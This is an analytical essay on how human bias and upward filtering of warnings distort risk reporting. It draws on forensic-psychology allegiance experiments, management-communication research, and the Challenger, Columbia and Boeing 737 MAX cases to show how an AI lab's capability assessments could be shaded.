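The experiment that most resembles a capability assessment comes from forensic psychology. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on psychologists and psychiatrists who were offered two days of free training in two standard instruments for assessing offenders if they would return to score case files for $400. When 108 of them returned, they first spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defense. The lawyer made mildly partisan remarks and hinted at more paid work, according to the Association for Psychological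 Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, but didn't ask for high or low scores. Both groups then scored the same files.

The experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores on average. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) gives a separate effect size for each of the two instruments in units of d, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports how often a prosecution expert's score was more than two standard errors above a defense expert's. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that big in fewer than 3% of pairs on the first instrument.

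| | Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| What experts score | Partly personality, such as whether someone is glib or superficially charming | Mostly facts on file, such as age and past offenses |
| Effect of the hiring side (d) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that a random prosecution expert scores higher than a random defense expert (50% if there is no bias) | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |
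| Pairs more than two standard errors apart in the expected direction | 29% | 18% to 20% |

The third row follows from the effect sizes if scores form a bell curve. The PCL-R effect sizes are only for the statistically significant differences. On the Static-99R, the difference was significant in at most one of the four cases.

Scores on the PCL-R probably shifted more because it leaves more to interpretation. Two honest experts can read the same file and disagree about whether an offender is superficially charming, so a slight bias can change the score even when both follow the scoring rules. They have much less room to disagree about how many convictions someone has.

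Experts still have to explain what a Static-99R score means. In *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that they reported and interpreted these scores differently depending on which side they usually worked for. Similarly, people at an AI lab might agree on a model's success rate on an automated test but disagree about whether the model would help a weapon-maker "significantly".

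Murrie and colleagues had no neutral group, so they could measure the gap between the two sides' scores but not how far either side had moved from an unbiased score. If the sides moved equally in opposite directions, each moved by half the gap, and that half is the more relevant figure for a company, where everyone works for the same side. The average gap was about three points on the 40-point PCL-R. The conventional cutoff for psychopathy is 30, so a three-point shift would change the label only for offenders who were already close to the cutoff. Bias in a capability assessment would likewise matter most for models near a threshold.

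The bias also could not be seen in any single report. In one case, prosecution experts' PCL-R scores ranged from about 12 to 35 and defense experts' from about 17 to 34, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). The researchers found nothing that distinguished the experts who were swayed from those who weren't. The experts tended to think that other people were vulnerable. Public employees pointed to private practitioners, and experienced evaluators pointed to beginners.

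This suggests, but doesn't prove, that many of them did not notice the bias. Some may have skewed their scores on purpose to get more paid work and kept quiet about it afterwards. Wilks's comparison is better evidence of a changed judgment because auditors in both groups had the same reason to please.

In real trials, lawyers can choose experts who already lean their way. Short cites an earlier study by Murrie and colleagues of 23 trials in Texas, where the gap between the two sides' PCL-R scores was larger (d = 1.03). Experts can also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Eighteen would work for the defense but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. The 2013 experiment removed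 both kinds of selection by assigning experts to sides at random, so it shows that the hiring side can have an effect by itself. It provides no evidence about whom AI labs hire or who applies.

### Do the results replicate?

Attempts to find the same bias in other legal judgments have had mixed results. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarizes an experiment by McAuliff and Arter in which 100 experts reviewed a police interview with a child. The points they planned to raise in court favored the side that had hired them when the interview was reasonably sound, but not when it was full of leading questions. Which side hired them did not significantly affect their ratings of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality in either case.

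Otzipka and Volbert (2026) found a similar split in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They assigned 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany to the defense, to a lawyer supporting the prosecution or to the court, and asked them to assess an allegation of child abuse. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants working for the defense emphasized evidence against the allegation more than those on the prosecution's side did. The researchers had planned for at least 206 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. In earlier experiments they review, Sauerland and colleagues created the bias with letters from opposing parties, but Arbiyah and colleagues tried this and failed. Short found the bias among 82 participants who read a police interrogation.

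The evidence for the MUM effect is stronger, since Dibble and others have reproduced it many times. There is also fairly good evidence that people emphasize what suits their side, but weaker evidence that their final ratings change. The large PCL-R effects may be near the upper end of what a short meeting can produce. For AI labs, we can therefore predict selective framing more confidently than changed conclusions.

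### What carries over to technical staff?

Auditors and forensic psychologists have professional duties to be objective, and the forensic experts had just completed training in the instruments they used. Their judgments still shifted without anyone ordering them to, and in the forensic experiment this happened after 15 minutes with a stranger. Training and working with data therefore may not make AI evaluators immune. Bias is most likely where the data leave room for interpretation, such as in deciding whether three near misses were flukes.

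The experiments can't show how common or how large the bias is at an AI lab, because none of them tested AI evaluators and most involved a single task or session. Murrie and colleagues argued that the bias would be stronger in real cases, where experts may deal with the same lawyer for months. An evaluator with years of loyalty to a company, and perhaps shares in it, has more reason to favor its interests than their participants had to favor the side that hired them. But colleagues can rerun an evaluator's tests, and an evaluator who clears a dangerous model may lose their reputation when users discover what it can do. Nobody has measured which of these influences is stronger.

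The experiments also don't show whether a lab's staff would overstate or understate risk. The prosecution's experts rated risk higher than the defense's did, and an evaluator whose boss is known for caution might also rate it higher. Courts hear from both sides, so a judge can see when two experts have scored the same person differently. The executives who decide on a launch may get only one assessment, which several managers may already have edited.

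## What happens to a warning as it passes through several levels of management?

A finding about a dangerous capability may pass through several managers before it reaches the people who decide on a launch. Each manager shortens it, usually working from the version they received and not from the original. The invented evaluator's three near misses might change like this:

1. Evaluator: in three of twenty runs, the model got past the last defence and then ran out of time.
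2. Team lead: the model made substantial progress in a few runs but never finished.
3. Head of evaluations: the model made some progress but did not succeed in any run.
4. Vice president: the model did not succeed in any run.
5. Summary for the chief executive: we found no clear evidence of this capability.

Each line is a defensible summary of the one above it, but a chief executive who sees only the last has no reason to ask whether the model would have succeeded with another hour.

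The economist Gordon Tullock, who had worked in the US Foreign Service for nine years, called this "whispering down the lane", after the children's game also known as telephone. In a passage from his book *Bureaucracy*, quoted on the economics website Econlib, he argues that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also grows with the complexity of the message.

Errors of this kind need not favor anyone, but Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that they often do. In his account, officials distort what they pass upward, and under many common conditions the distortions accumulate with each level. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed and wanted. Downs listed these ideas as hypotheses, without data, but Huber (1986), in *A Study of Organizational Information Search,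 Acquisition, Storage and Retrieval*, says Downs had interviewed administrators extensively.

### How small changes add up

In this invented example, an engineer puts the chance of a failure at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Four managers in turn each halve the odds before passing the estimate up.

| Who is speaking | Odds of failure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| First manager | 1 to 18 | 5.3% |
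| Second manager | 1 to 36 | 2.7% |
| Third manager | 1 to 72 | 1.4% |
| Fourth manager | 1 to 144 | 0.7% |

Each of the four managers changes the warning only a little, but the changes add up, as did the ten test results that each looked slightly reassuring. A risk that might have stopped a launch now might not come up at the meeting.

This happens only because all four managers shift the odds in the same direction. If each were as likely to double the odds as to halve them, the 10% would arrive unchanged three times in eight. Top management would hear 0.7% only one time in sixteen, and 64% equally often. So the effect depends heavily on whether the managers share a reason to shift the odds one way, such as a launch date they all know about.

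### Why leaders can't just multiply back

A chief executive who suspects shading might try to undo it by multiplying the odds by 16. That recovers the engineer's estimate only if all four managers halved the odds, and the chief executive doesn't know what each of them did. The same 0.7% could have started out as very different numbers:

| What the four managers did | What the engineer originally said |
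|---|---|
| All four passed the estimate on unchanged | 0.7% |
| Two halved the odds and two left them alone | 2.7% |
| All four halved the odds | 10% |
| All four cut the odds to a third | 36% |

A standard correction also penalizes honest teams. Multiplying the odds by 16 turns an honest estimate of 0.7% into 10%, and an honest 10% into 64%. A team that learns about the correction has a new reason to lower its next estimate, because otherwise the chief executive will think its project is much more dangerous than it is.

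Asking managers how much they lowered a risk estimate won't help if they have come to believe the lower number. Leaders may not guess the amount well either, since the auditors in Wilks's second experiment did not expect the timing of a supervisor's opinion to affect subordinates' agreement with it. Downs thought top officials needed a second source of information. Duplicate channels and routes that bypass middle management let a leader compare two versions of the same message and see how much has changed, although they look wasteful.

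### How much gets through one level?

Experiments from the 1970s give a rough idea of how much information people pass to a superior. Barndt (1981), in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, compares two sets of these experiments, in which independent judges decided beforehand which items were important. O'Reilly and Roberts found that participants playing managers in a personnel department passed on 72% of the important information. Boyles and Wicker found that participants playing roles in research and development projects passed on 63% in one experiment and 77% in another.

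If each of four levels passed on 72% of the important items it received, 27% of those items would reach the top. The true figure could be higher, because an item that one manager thinks is worth passing on will probably seem worth passing on to the next.

*Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (Read, 1962) studied 52 pairs of superiors and subordinates at three industrial companies and found that communication was less accurate when the subordinate was keener on promotion. Communication counted as accurate if the two agreed about which of the subordinate's problems were hardest. This measure is indirect, because a boss who doesn't listen may misjudge problems that a subordinate has described accurately.

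Insecurity may matter as well as ambition. In *Communication Distortion*, Athanassiades (1972) reported that distortion by police officers was related to how secure they felt. In a 1973 study of two occupational groups, Athanassiades linked distortion to both insecurity and a strong drive to get ahead, and found less of it among people with more autonomy.

The result for ambition has not held up well. Barndt reports that O'Reilly found only weak statistical support for it in 1978 and concluded that ambition mattered little. Burchette and colleagues reached the same conclusion after studying four organizations. The evidence for trust is stronger. In all four studies that Barndt reviews on this point, including those by Read and by O'Reilly and Roberts, people who trusted their superior more also communicated more openly or accurately. But O'Reilly found that even trusting subordinates were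 biased against passing on unfavorable information.

It isn't clear how much of the link between trust and candor is cause and effect. Staff may tell a boss more because they trust them, but a boss who reacts well to the truth may also earn their trust. If trust mainly results from how managers have treated past warnings, a lab will achieve very little by asking staff to be more trusting.

Another problem with questionnaires about distortion is that they rely on people to admit to it. *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* used an index of how inclined senior civilian employees of the US Army were to distort bad news for their superiors. It compared the index with four characteristics, including the quality of the employee's relationship with their boss and their tolerance of ambiguity. It found weak correlations with parts of the index, but no conclusive link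 with any of the four. Perhaps none of them matters much, but people who distort on purpose have a reason to hide it, so the index could easily have missed a real link.

Nearly all of this research concerns one subordinate and one superior. It supports the idea that a warning can weaken as it passes up one level, but the claim that it keeps weakening over four or five levels still rests mostly on arithmetic and case studies.

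### What senior managers notice

Senior managers may feel well informed even when the information that reaches them has been distorted. Tourish and Robson audited a European health-care organization where staff seldom gave senior managers feedback. Before the audit, they explained ingratiation to the top team. Every member said that staff felt free to speak openly to senior managers, and that the team themselves were determined to avoid ingratiation.

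By contrast, the 146 staff who completed the survey said they needed to send more information about important issues than they did. On a scale from 1 (very little) to 5 (very great), they rated the amount they sent at 2.8 and the amount they needed to send at 4.0. First-line managers, who stand between ordinary staff and more senior managers, felt the greatest need to send more.

Views differed especially sharply on the general managers one level below the top team. The top team had recently appointed them, now considered them incompetent, and blamed them for many of the organization's problems. In the 15 interviews, people at other levels routinely said the job was impossible because each general manager had to coordinate seven care groups in one area while dealing with seven directors who also gave those groups instructions. No member of the top team mentioned this explanation, although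 it was common knowledge almost everywhere else.

Tourish and Robson then gave the top team a written report. The managers accepted the good findings and disputed the bad ones, as Tourish has seen at many companies. They insisted that the sample was too small, consulted a statistician who told them it was large enough, and ignored the answer. A new member of the team had privately called her colleagues "a bunch of control freaks", but in the meeting she agreed with them, sometimes just as stridently. The team decided to suppress the report.

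A warning can also reach managers and still have no effect. Staff who see this happen have less reason to raise concerns again, and if they stay silent, their silence will look like contentment to the managers.

Selective attention may help explain why managers think they hear plenty of criticism. Tourish and Robson cite a study by Baron in which managers and subordinates perceived the same amount of positive feedback, but managers perceived many more instances of negative feedback than subordinates did. A manager who remembers every complaint can sincerely overestimate how many there were. Tourish and Robson's audit covers only one organization, and they weren't neutral observers of the meeting they describe, because the managers there were responding to their work.

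### Software projects and Nokia

Software projects are a closer comparison for AI labs, because outsiders can't easily inspect an unfinished program and executives depend on what the project's manager tells them. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*, surveyed project managers and estimated that they biased 60% of their status reports. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so roughly 40% of reports were too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. A manager might make a report too pessimistic to get more time or staff, for instance.

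These proportions suggest that the fall from 10% to 0.7% is an extreme case. Suppose that each of the four managers independently halves the odds 40% of the time, doubles them 20% of the time and otherwise leaves them alone. The figure that reaches the top would then most often be about 5%, and it would fall to 0.7% in fewer than 3% of cases. But independence is an optimistic assumption. If all four managers know that the chief executive badly wants to launch, they may all lower the estimate, which would bring the final figure closer to the 0.7% in the first illustration.

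In *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith, Iacovou and Thompson (2014) draw on a series of studies to warn that putting a senior executive in charge of a project can increase misreporting. Companies often do this to show that the project matters. They also found that executives often ignore bad news when they receive it, much as the health-care managers did.

The best-known case of optimistic reporting on software comes from the phone maker Nokia. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts to explain the company's decline between 2005 and 2010. Top managers, afraid of competitors and shareholders, pushed middle managers to deliver software faster without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers were afraid of their superiors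 and of one another, so they kept quiet or gave optimistic reports on the software's progress. As a result, top managers overestimated what the company could build and asked for more.

In this account, the middle managers might have spoken up sooner if top managers had told them how much depended on the software, and the top managers might have changed their plans if middle managers had told them its true state. The same could happen at an AI lab whose leaders fear that a competitor will launch first, since the pressure they put on staff would make an accurate report more valuable and harder to give.

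Vuori and Huy's interviewees were looking back on a famous failure, and people who know the outcome tend to remember more warnings and more fear. Nokia also had other problems, including a strong new competitor in Apple. The study makes a good case that optimistic reporting contributed to the decline, but it can't show whether honest reports would have saved the company, or how many successful companies had equally frightened middle managers.

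### When filtering helps

Executives need summaries. If every manager has five subordinates and everyone at the bottom writes one page a week, a chief executive four levels up would have to read 625 pages weekly without them. The Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6* cites a rule from Downs that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from. A chief executive who insisted on reading complete test logs would therefore hear from fewer teams and might miss a warning from one of the others.

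Huber distinguishes summarizing a message, which shortens it but preserves its meaning, from modifying it, which changes its meaning. Researchers have written a great deal about modification and very little about successful summaries. Huber suggests this is because success is less exciting. If so, the published research probably makes hierarchies look worse at passing on information than they are.

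Boyles and Wicker provide rare evidence of filtering that partly worked. Between 83% and 85% of what their participants passed on to their superiors was important. Combined with their other figures, this implies that participants passed on 63% to 77% of the important information but only about a third of the unimportant information. O'Reilly and Roberts's participants were less discriminating, passing on 73% of all the information and 72% of the important information.

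A larger organization can also collect more information. An Econlib article on expert advice argues that adding people to a bureaucracy of experts helps it find out more but makes transmission less reliable, so some intermediate size should be best. A lab with specialist teams for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement will probably discover dangers that a single small team would miss, even if some detail disappears on the way up.

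Missing detail is most dangerous when managers report only exceptions. Huber points out that in such a system the absence of a report is itself a message. If a warehouse sends no out-of-stock notice, for example, people assume it has stock. Executives who expect to hear only about problems will read silence as good news, and they cannot tell a test that found nothing from one whose three near misses were left out of a report two levels below them.

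## How can risk information be distorted when every procedure is followed?

A vice president who drops three near misses from a summary may not have broken any rule. A safety procedure usually sets out who runs which tests, who signs the results and when they meet. The people who follow it still have to decide:

- which question to ask, since "did the model succeed?" and "would it have succeeded with another hour?" can have different answers
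- who has to prove their case, the people who want to launch or the people who want to wait
- which surprises count as anomalies that somebody must record and explain
- which findings belong in the summary

The burden of proof alone can determine whether a company launches a model. If the evidence leaves a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, a company that launches only when it is 95% sure of safety will wait, while a company that waits only when it is 95% sure of danger will launch. The two would disagree about any model whose chance of being dangerous lies between 5% and 95%, even if they had the same data and everyone was honest.

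### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped from one of its two booster rockets because a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, failed to seal a joint.

NASA had a careful procedure for catching such problems. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly. NASA's project managers, then its shuttle program manager, and finally its head of space flight held reviews, each relying on material from the level below. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that everyone had followed this process in a procedural sense. But the O-ring problem appeared nowhere in several inches of paperwork.

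Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, and since 1982 NASA had classed the seal as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after worse damage than usual, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a constraint on later launches. He then waived it six times in a row. Neither Arnold Aldrich, the program manager, nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

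Aldrich later testified that each project had to log its anomalies and send them to his office. The booster project did not consider O-ring erosion an anomaly, so it left the erosion out of the log. The readiness reviews also covered the erosion in less and less detail. An early one gave measurements, a later one referred back to them, and the ones after that noted only that erosion had happened again and was not a concern. The Presidential Commission found that as the joint problems grew, NASA minimized them in management briefings.

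The forecast for the launch was about 26°F, far colder than for any earlier flight. The warning then went through these steps on January 27:

1. At about 2:30 p.m., engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, heard the forecast. They worried that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly.
2. At 5:45 p.m., they raised this in a call with Marshall. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager there, heard a recommendation to delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions that needed study. Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich, and Reinartz decided not to.
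3. At 8:45 p.m., in a second call, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, admitted that he could not quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by it, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.
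4. At 10:30 p.m., Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend launching.
5. At 11 p.m., Thiokol presented the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.
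6. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about rough seas in the area where ships would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that his own level of management had resolved that issue.

At five the next morning, Marshall's director asked what had happened. He was told of a concern that everyone had agreed was no problem, though the dispute had lasted more than two hours.

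Lund gave the clearest account of why he changed his mind. He said Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night its managers were trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. He said he did not notice the reversal until several days later.

No engineer could have proved that all the joints would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out in the hearing that five of them had not failed on the flight. The engineers were still right to oppose the launch.

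The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. This is close to anticipatory compliance, since nobody at Marshall ordered them to change their recommendation and Hardy had said he would accept a refusal. But Marshall criticized the recommendation openly, which is a stronger signal from a customer than a hint. The senior vice president testified that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, though a manager defending the decision might be expected to say that.

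### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

Feynman also asked people how likely a shuttle flight was to end in a fatal failure. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports estimates ranging from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

His figures for the main engines show a less tidy division:

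| Who made the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate 33 times lower than that of Marshall's engineers and only ten times higher than management's, so an engineering degree evidently didn't guarantee caution. The manufacturer's engineers may have had good technical reasons for their lower figure, but the difference also resembles the gap between forensic experts who believed they were working for opposite sides.

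The estimates are separate answers, so they don't show that managers took an engineer's figure and reduced it. Feynman didn't know whether management's number was for internal use or for outsiders. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) describes one way management's number could have arisen. Assessors first chose a word for the risk and later converted it to a number, with "occasional" becoming 1 in 10,000 and "remote" 1 in 100,000. Changing "occasional" to "remote" could therefore make a risk look ten times smaller.

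NASA officials defended their figure by pointing to past success. But if the true risk was 1 in 100, the 24 flights before Challenger still had a 79% chance of all returning safely (0.99 to the 24th power), so a perfect record was almost as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. The shuttle flew 135 missions in total, and two ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

Feynman found that officials had also loosened the definition of failure. US aviation regulators counted any crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. NASA initially required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the operating time of the engine it was certifying. By 1986 it allowed some blades to run for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had first found cracks. Some officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, a definition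 under which no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that the blades might be safe for a single mission, but about two-thirds of the sets tested for longer than the limit had cracked.

### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study the Challenger disaster as a case of misconduct but ended up disagreeing with the Commission. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls checking the three most controversial rule violations alleged in the Commission's report against NASA's own procedures and finding that all three actions had complied with the rules.

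Vaughan found that a safety constraint required an extra review before launch, and that a waiver was the signed record of an exception granted after that review. The Commission had treated Mulloy's waivers as a way of ignoring a constraint. The words "acceptable risk," which astonished Feynman when he read them on the booster charts, also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle. A document written before the first flight required engineers to decide whether the dangers they could not remove were acceptable. Even Boisjoly's warning of a "catastrophe" used an official category that covered more than 700 parts.

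More importantly, Vaughan found that managers and engineers had accepted the erosion together. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the earlier assessments that called the erosion an acceptable risk. Over several years, inspectors repeatedly found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. Each time, engineers analyzed it, concluded that the seal had enough margin, and set a limit based on what they had seen. The next successful flight made that limit a precedent. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group gradually accepts signs of danger that it once treated as abnormal.

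The danger looked less obvious at the time than it does now. Several flights without damage might follow one with damage, so a repair seemed to have worked. Some damage came from conditions that engineers did not expect to recur. Once erosion became common, it seemed normal for the shuttle.

Vaughan also argues that no individual had to hide anything, because NASA's structure obscured how serious the problem was. She calls this structural secrecy. Reviewers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top review, the material had been cut to two pages, presented in ten minutes, and the contradictory data was gone. Safety staff depended on the project's engineers to tell them what was serious.

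On this view, the final teleconference was one more decision of the same kind. Participants expected engineers to support their arguments with data, and Boisjoly did not have enough. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference. The Commission heard from the seven who had opposed the launch but not from those who favored it, so its hearings made the engineers look more united than they were.

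### Which reading does the evidence support?

The evidence about the years before the launch favors Vaughan's account. If engineers had been telling managers what they wanted to hear, their private views should have been more pessimistic than their reports. Vaughan read the reports alongside transcripts of 160 interviews and found that even Boisjoly had considered the boosters an acceptable risk until the night of the teleconference. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) also blamed years of poor technical judgment more than poor communication. It found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, including through a detailed briefing at headquarters. But top managers could have known about the erosion without knowing about the constraint, the waivers or the teleconference.

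The Commission's interpretation is stronger for the last few hours. After a customer attacked their recommendation, Thiokol's managers reversed it in half an hour with very little new data. One of them did recall a point they had not made clearly before, that damaged O-rings had still sealed in tests. But the House committee concluded that Marshall's reaction led Thiokol's managers to discount sound engineering concerns. It also found that Reinartz may have broken NASA's policy by not reporting the teleconference to the head of space flight, so perhaps not every rule was followed.

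Vaughan points out that NASA often delayed launches. It had delayed this one three times, and the same booster engineers had once brought about a two-month delay. That counts against the idea that nobody dared to stop a flight. But people who readily delay a launch for a reason everyone recognizes may still find it hard to delay one for a danger they can't quantify.

Some of Vaughan's own evidence sounds like deference. One engineer regretted not doing everything possible to stop the launch, but said, "I'm not of that grade structure." Another said that nobody has to tell you the schedule matters when you see people working nights and weekends. Vaughan treats these remarks as signs of a shared culture. They also describe well how people can learn what their superiors want without being told, so the explanations from culture and from deference overlap more than the dispute suggests.

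Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. He said she made them sound like puppets. The others' agreement is weak support, because many of them had reason to prefer an account that called the launch a mistake. Allinson argues that calling it a mistake hides a choice. Middle managers could have reported the dispute even if the rules did not require it, and senior officials testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known, though such testimony is easy to give after a disaster. Allinson's moral objection could still be right even if Vaughan correctly explains how the managers came to believe in the launch.

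### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA changed its procedures to record all anomalies, track them over time, and let engineers take part in every level of the readiness review. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights too. A few days after the accident, the program manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

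Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the board that investigated the Columbia accident found the same pattern as in the Challenger accident. Engineers had repeatedly judged the foam safe, and each successful flight had strengthened that belief. NASA had created a central safety office, as the Challenger commission recommended, but had not given it the direct authority the commission wanted. Local safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check.

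While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area, but managers did not pursue the request. Without pictures, the engineers had little chance of proving that the damage was dangerous. As with Thiokol, requiring proof of danger favored continuing when the data were poor, and this time managers could have obtained better data.

The board's agreement with Vaughan is not independent confirmation, because she joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. The recurrence is still informative, since better records and wider attendance at meetings did not prevent people from explaining away a familiar warning. Vaughan also criticizes the Challenger commission for failing to mention how managers' power over engineers stifled the engineers' contributions, so her account allows that deference may have played a part.

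### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing made its crucial judgment at the start, when it responded to a new Airbus model by modifying the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, as described in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026). This was faster and cheaper, and if regulators accepted the plane as a variant of the old one, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training. An assessor who compares a plane with its predecessor can easily give less attention to dangers in the new design as a whole.

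One of the additions was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing first intended it for rare situations, then gave it more power and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two planes, and both crashed.

Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so their employer had a commercial interest in their findings. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that Boeing cited the system's good record on a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the tanker's version differed in important ways.

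Barkett and colleagues present Boeing as another case of normalized deviance, but it is less convincing than Challenger. They write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that commercial pressure overrode their concerns. The NASA engineers, by contrast, sincerely thought erosion was acceptable.

### How well do the lessons apply to AI?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI labs face four conditions found in past disasters: pressure to launch, false confidence from earlier success, an organizational structure that hides risks, and weak independent oversight. Labs judge their own models against their own standards, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's plane. Each release without a catastrophe can make people more confident in the model and the tests.

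That confidence would rest on even less evidence than NASA had. If every release carried a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe, five in a row would still go well 77% of the time. Each new model also differs from the last, so a safe release is weaker evidence about the next model than a safe shuttle flight was about the same shuttle. Labs do get far more feedback on ordinary failures, because millions of people use their models, but they can't learn much from it about very rare failures.

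A group can only normalize deviance if it has some idea of what is normal. NASA had designed its O-rings not to erode, and inspectors could measure any erosion. AI has few such settled standards. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger. The lack of standards at least makes drift harder to demonstrate, because critics can't easily point to the standard people have abandoned.

They acknowledge having no direct proof that the process is under way at AI labs. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their safety policies, but both might also happen at organizations that are learning from experience. They suggest tracking successive policy revisions, which should follow new safety information if labs are learning and competitors' moves if labs are drifting.

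This test is useful, but a rival's release can be both a competitive threat and new evidence about risk, so timing alone won't always show which explanation is right. The test would also miss an evaluator who interprets the same results more favorably under an unchanged policy.

AI labs know more about these dangers than NASA did in 1986. Many of their staff study how safety efforts fail, and several companies discuss the risks publicly. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness doesn't help enough if the organization stays the same. The Columbia disaster gives this some support, since NASA had every reason to remember Challenger. But Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them well, so the cases show how drift can happen but not how often. A review they cite found signs of drift across 33 studies in several industries, but those studies also applied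 the concept to organizations where it seemed relevant.

Kroll and colleagues are more confident that the old lessons apply. They think people wrongly treat AI as a completely new kind of technology, when past disasters usually involved hazards somebody already knew about. They reject the focus on hypothetical catastrophes from future AI, which the labs' capability thresholds mainly address. Their warnings about symbolic compliance, where people carry out safety activities without reducing the risk, would apply to both known hazards and hypothetical catastrophes.

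One example is a model that helped decide which patients should receive extra medical care. Its developers were worried about bias, but they used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients in the US spend less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers could have measured costs perfectly and still got the wrong answer, without trying to please anyone.

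An AI lab could make a similar mistake by testing whether a model can break into a network on its own, when the more realistic danger is a skilled criminal using it as an assistant. Evaluators could run the test correctly and report every near miss. If the result was reassuring and the launch was days away, their managers would have little reason to ask whether it was the right test.

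## How could it bias an AI lab's capability assessments?

In a capability assessment, evaluators have to choose the right test and decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, what to do with runs that went wrong, how to interpret a score near the threshold and how to word the conclusion. Someone who knows which answer is welcome could favor it in any of these decisions without misreporting a result.

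### Choices that a score can't settle

Evaluators begin by turning a threshold written in words into tasks they can score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the new model's abilities and safety, includes a threshold called AI R&D-4 (R&D stands for research and development). A model reaches it if it could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. No practical test lasts as long as a job, so the company used shorter tasks, such as speeding up code and training small models. Someone had to judge which tasks could stand in for the job and which scores were high enough to worry about.

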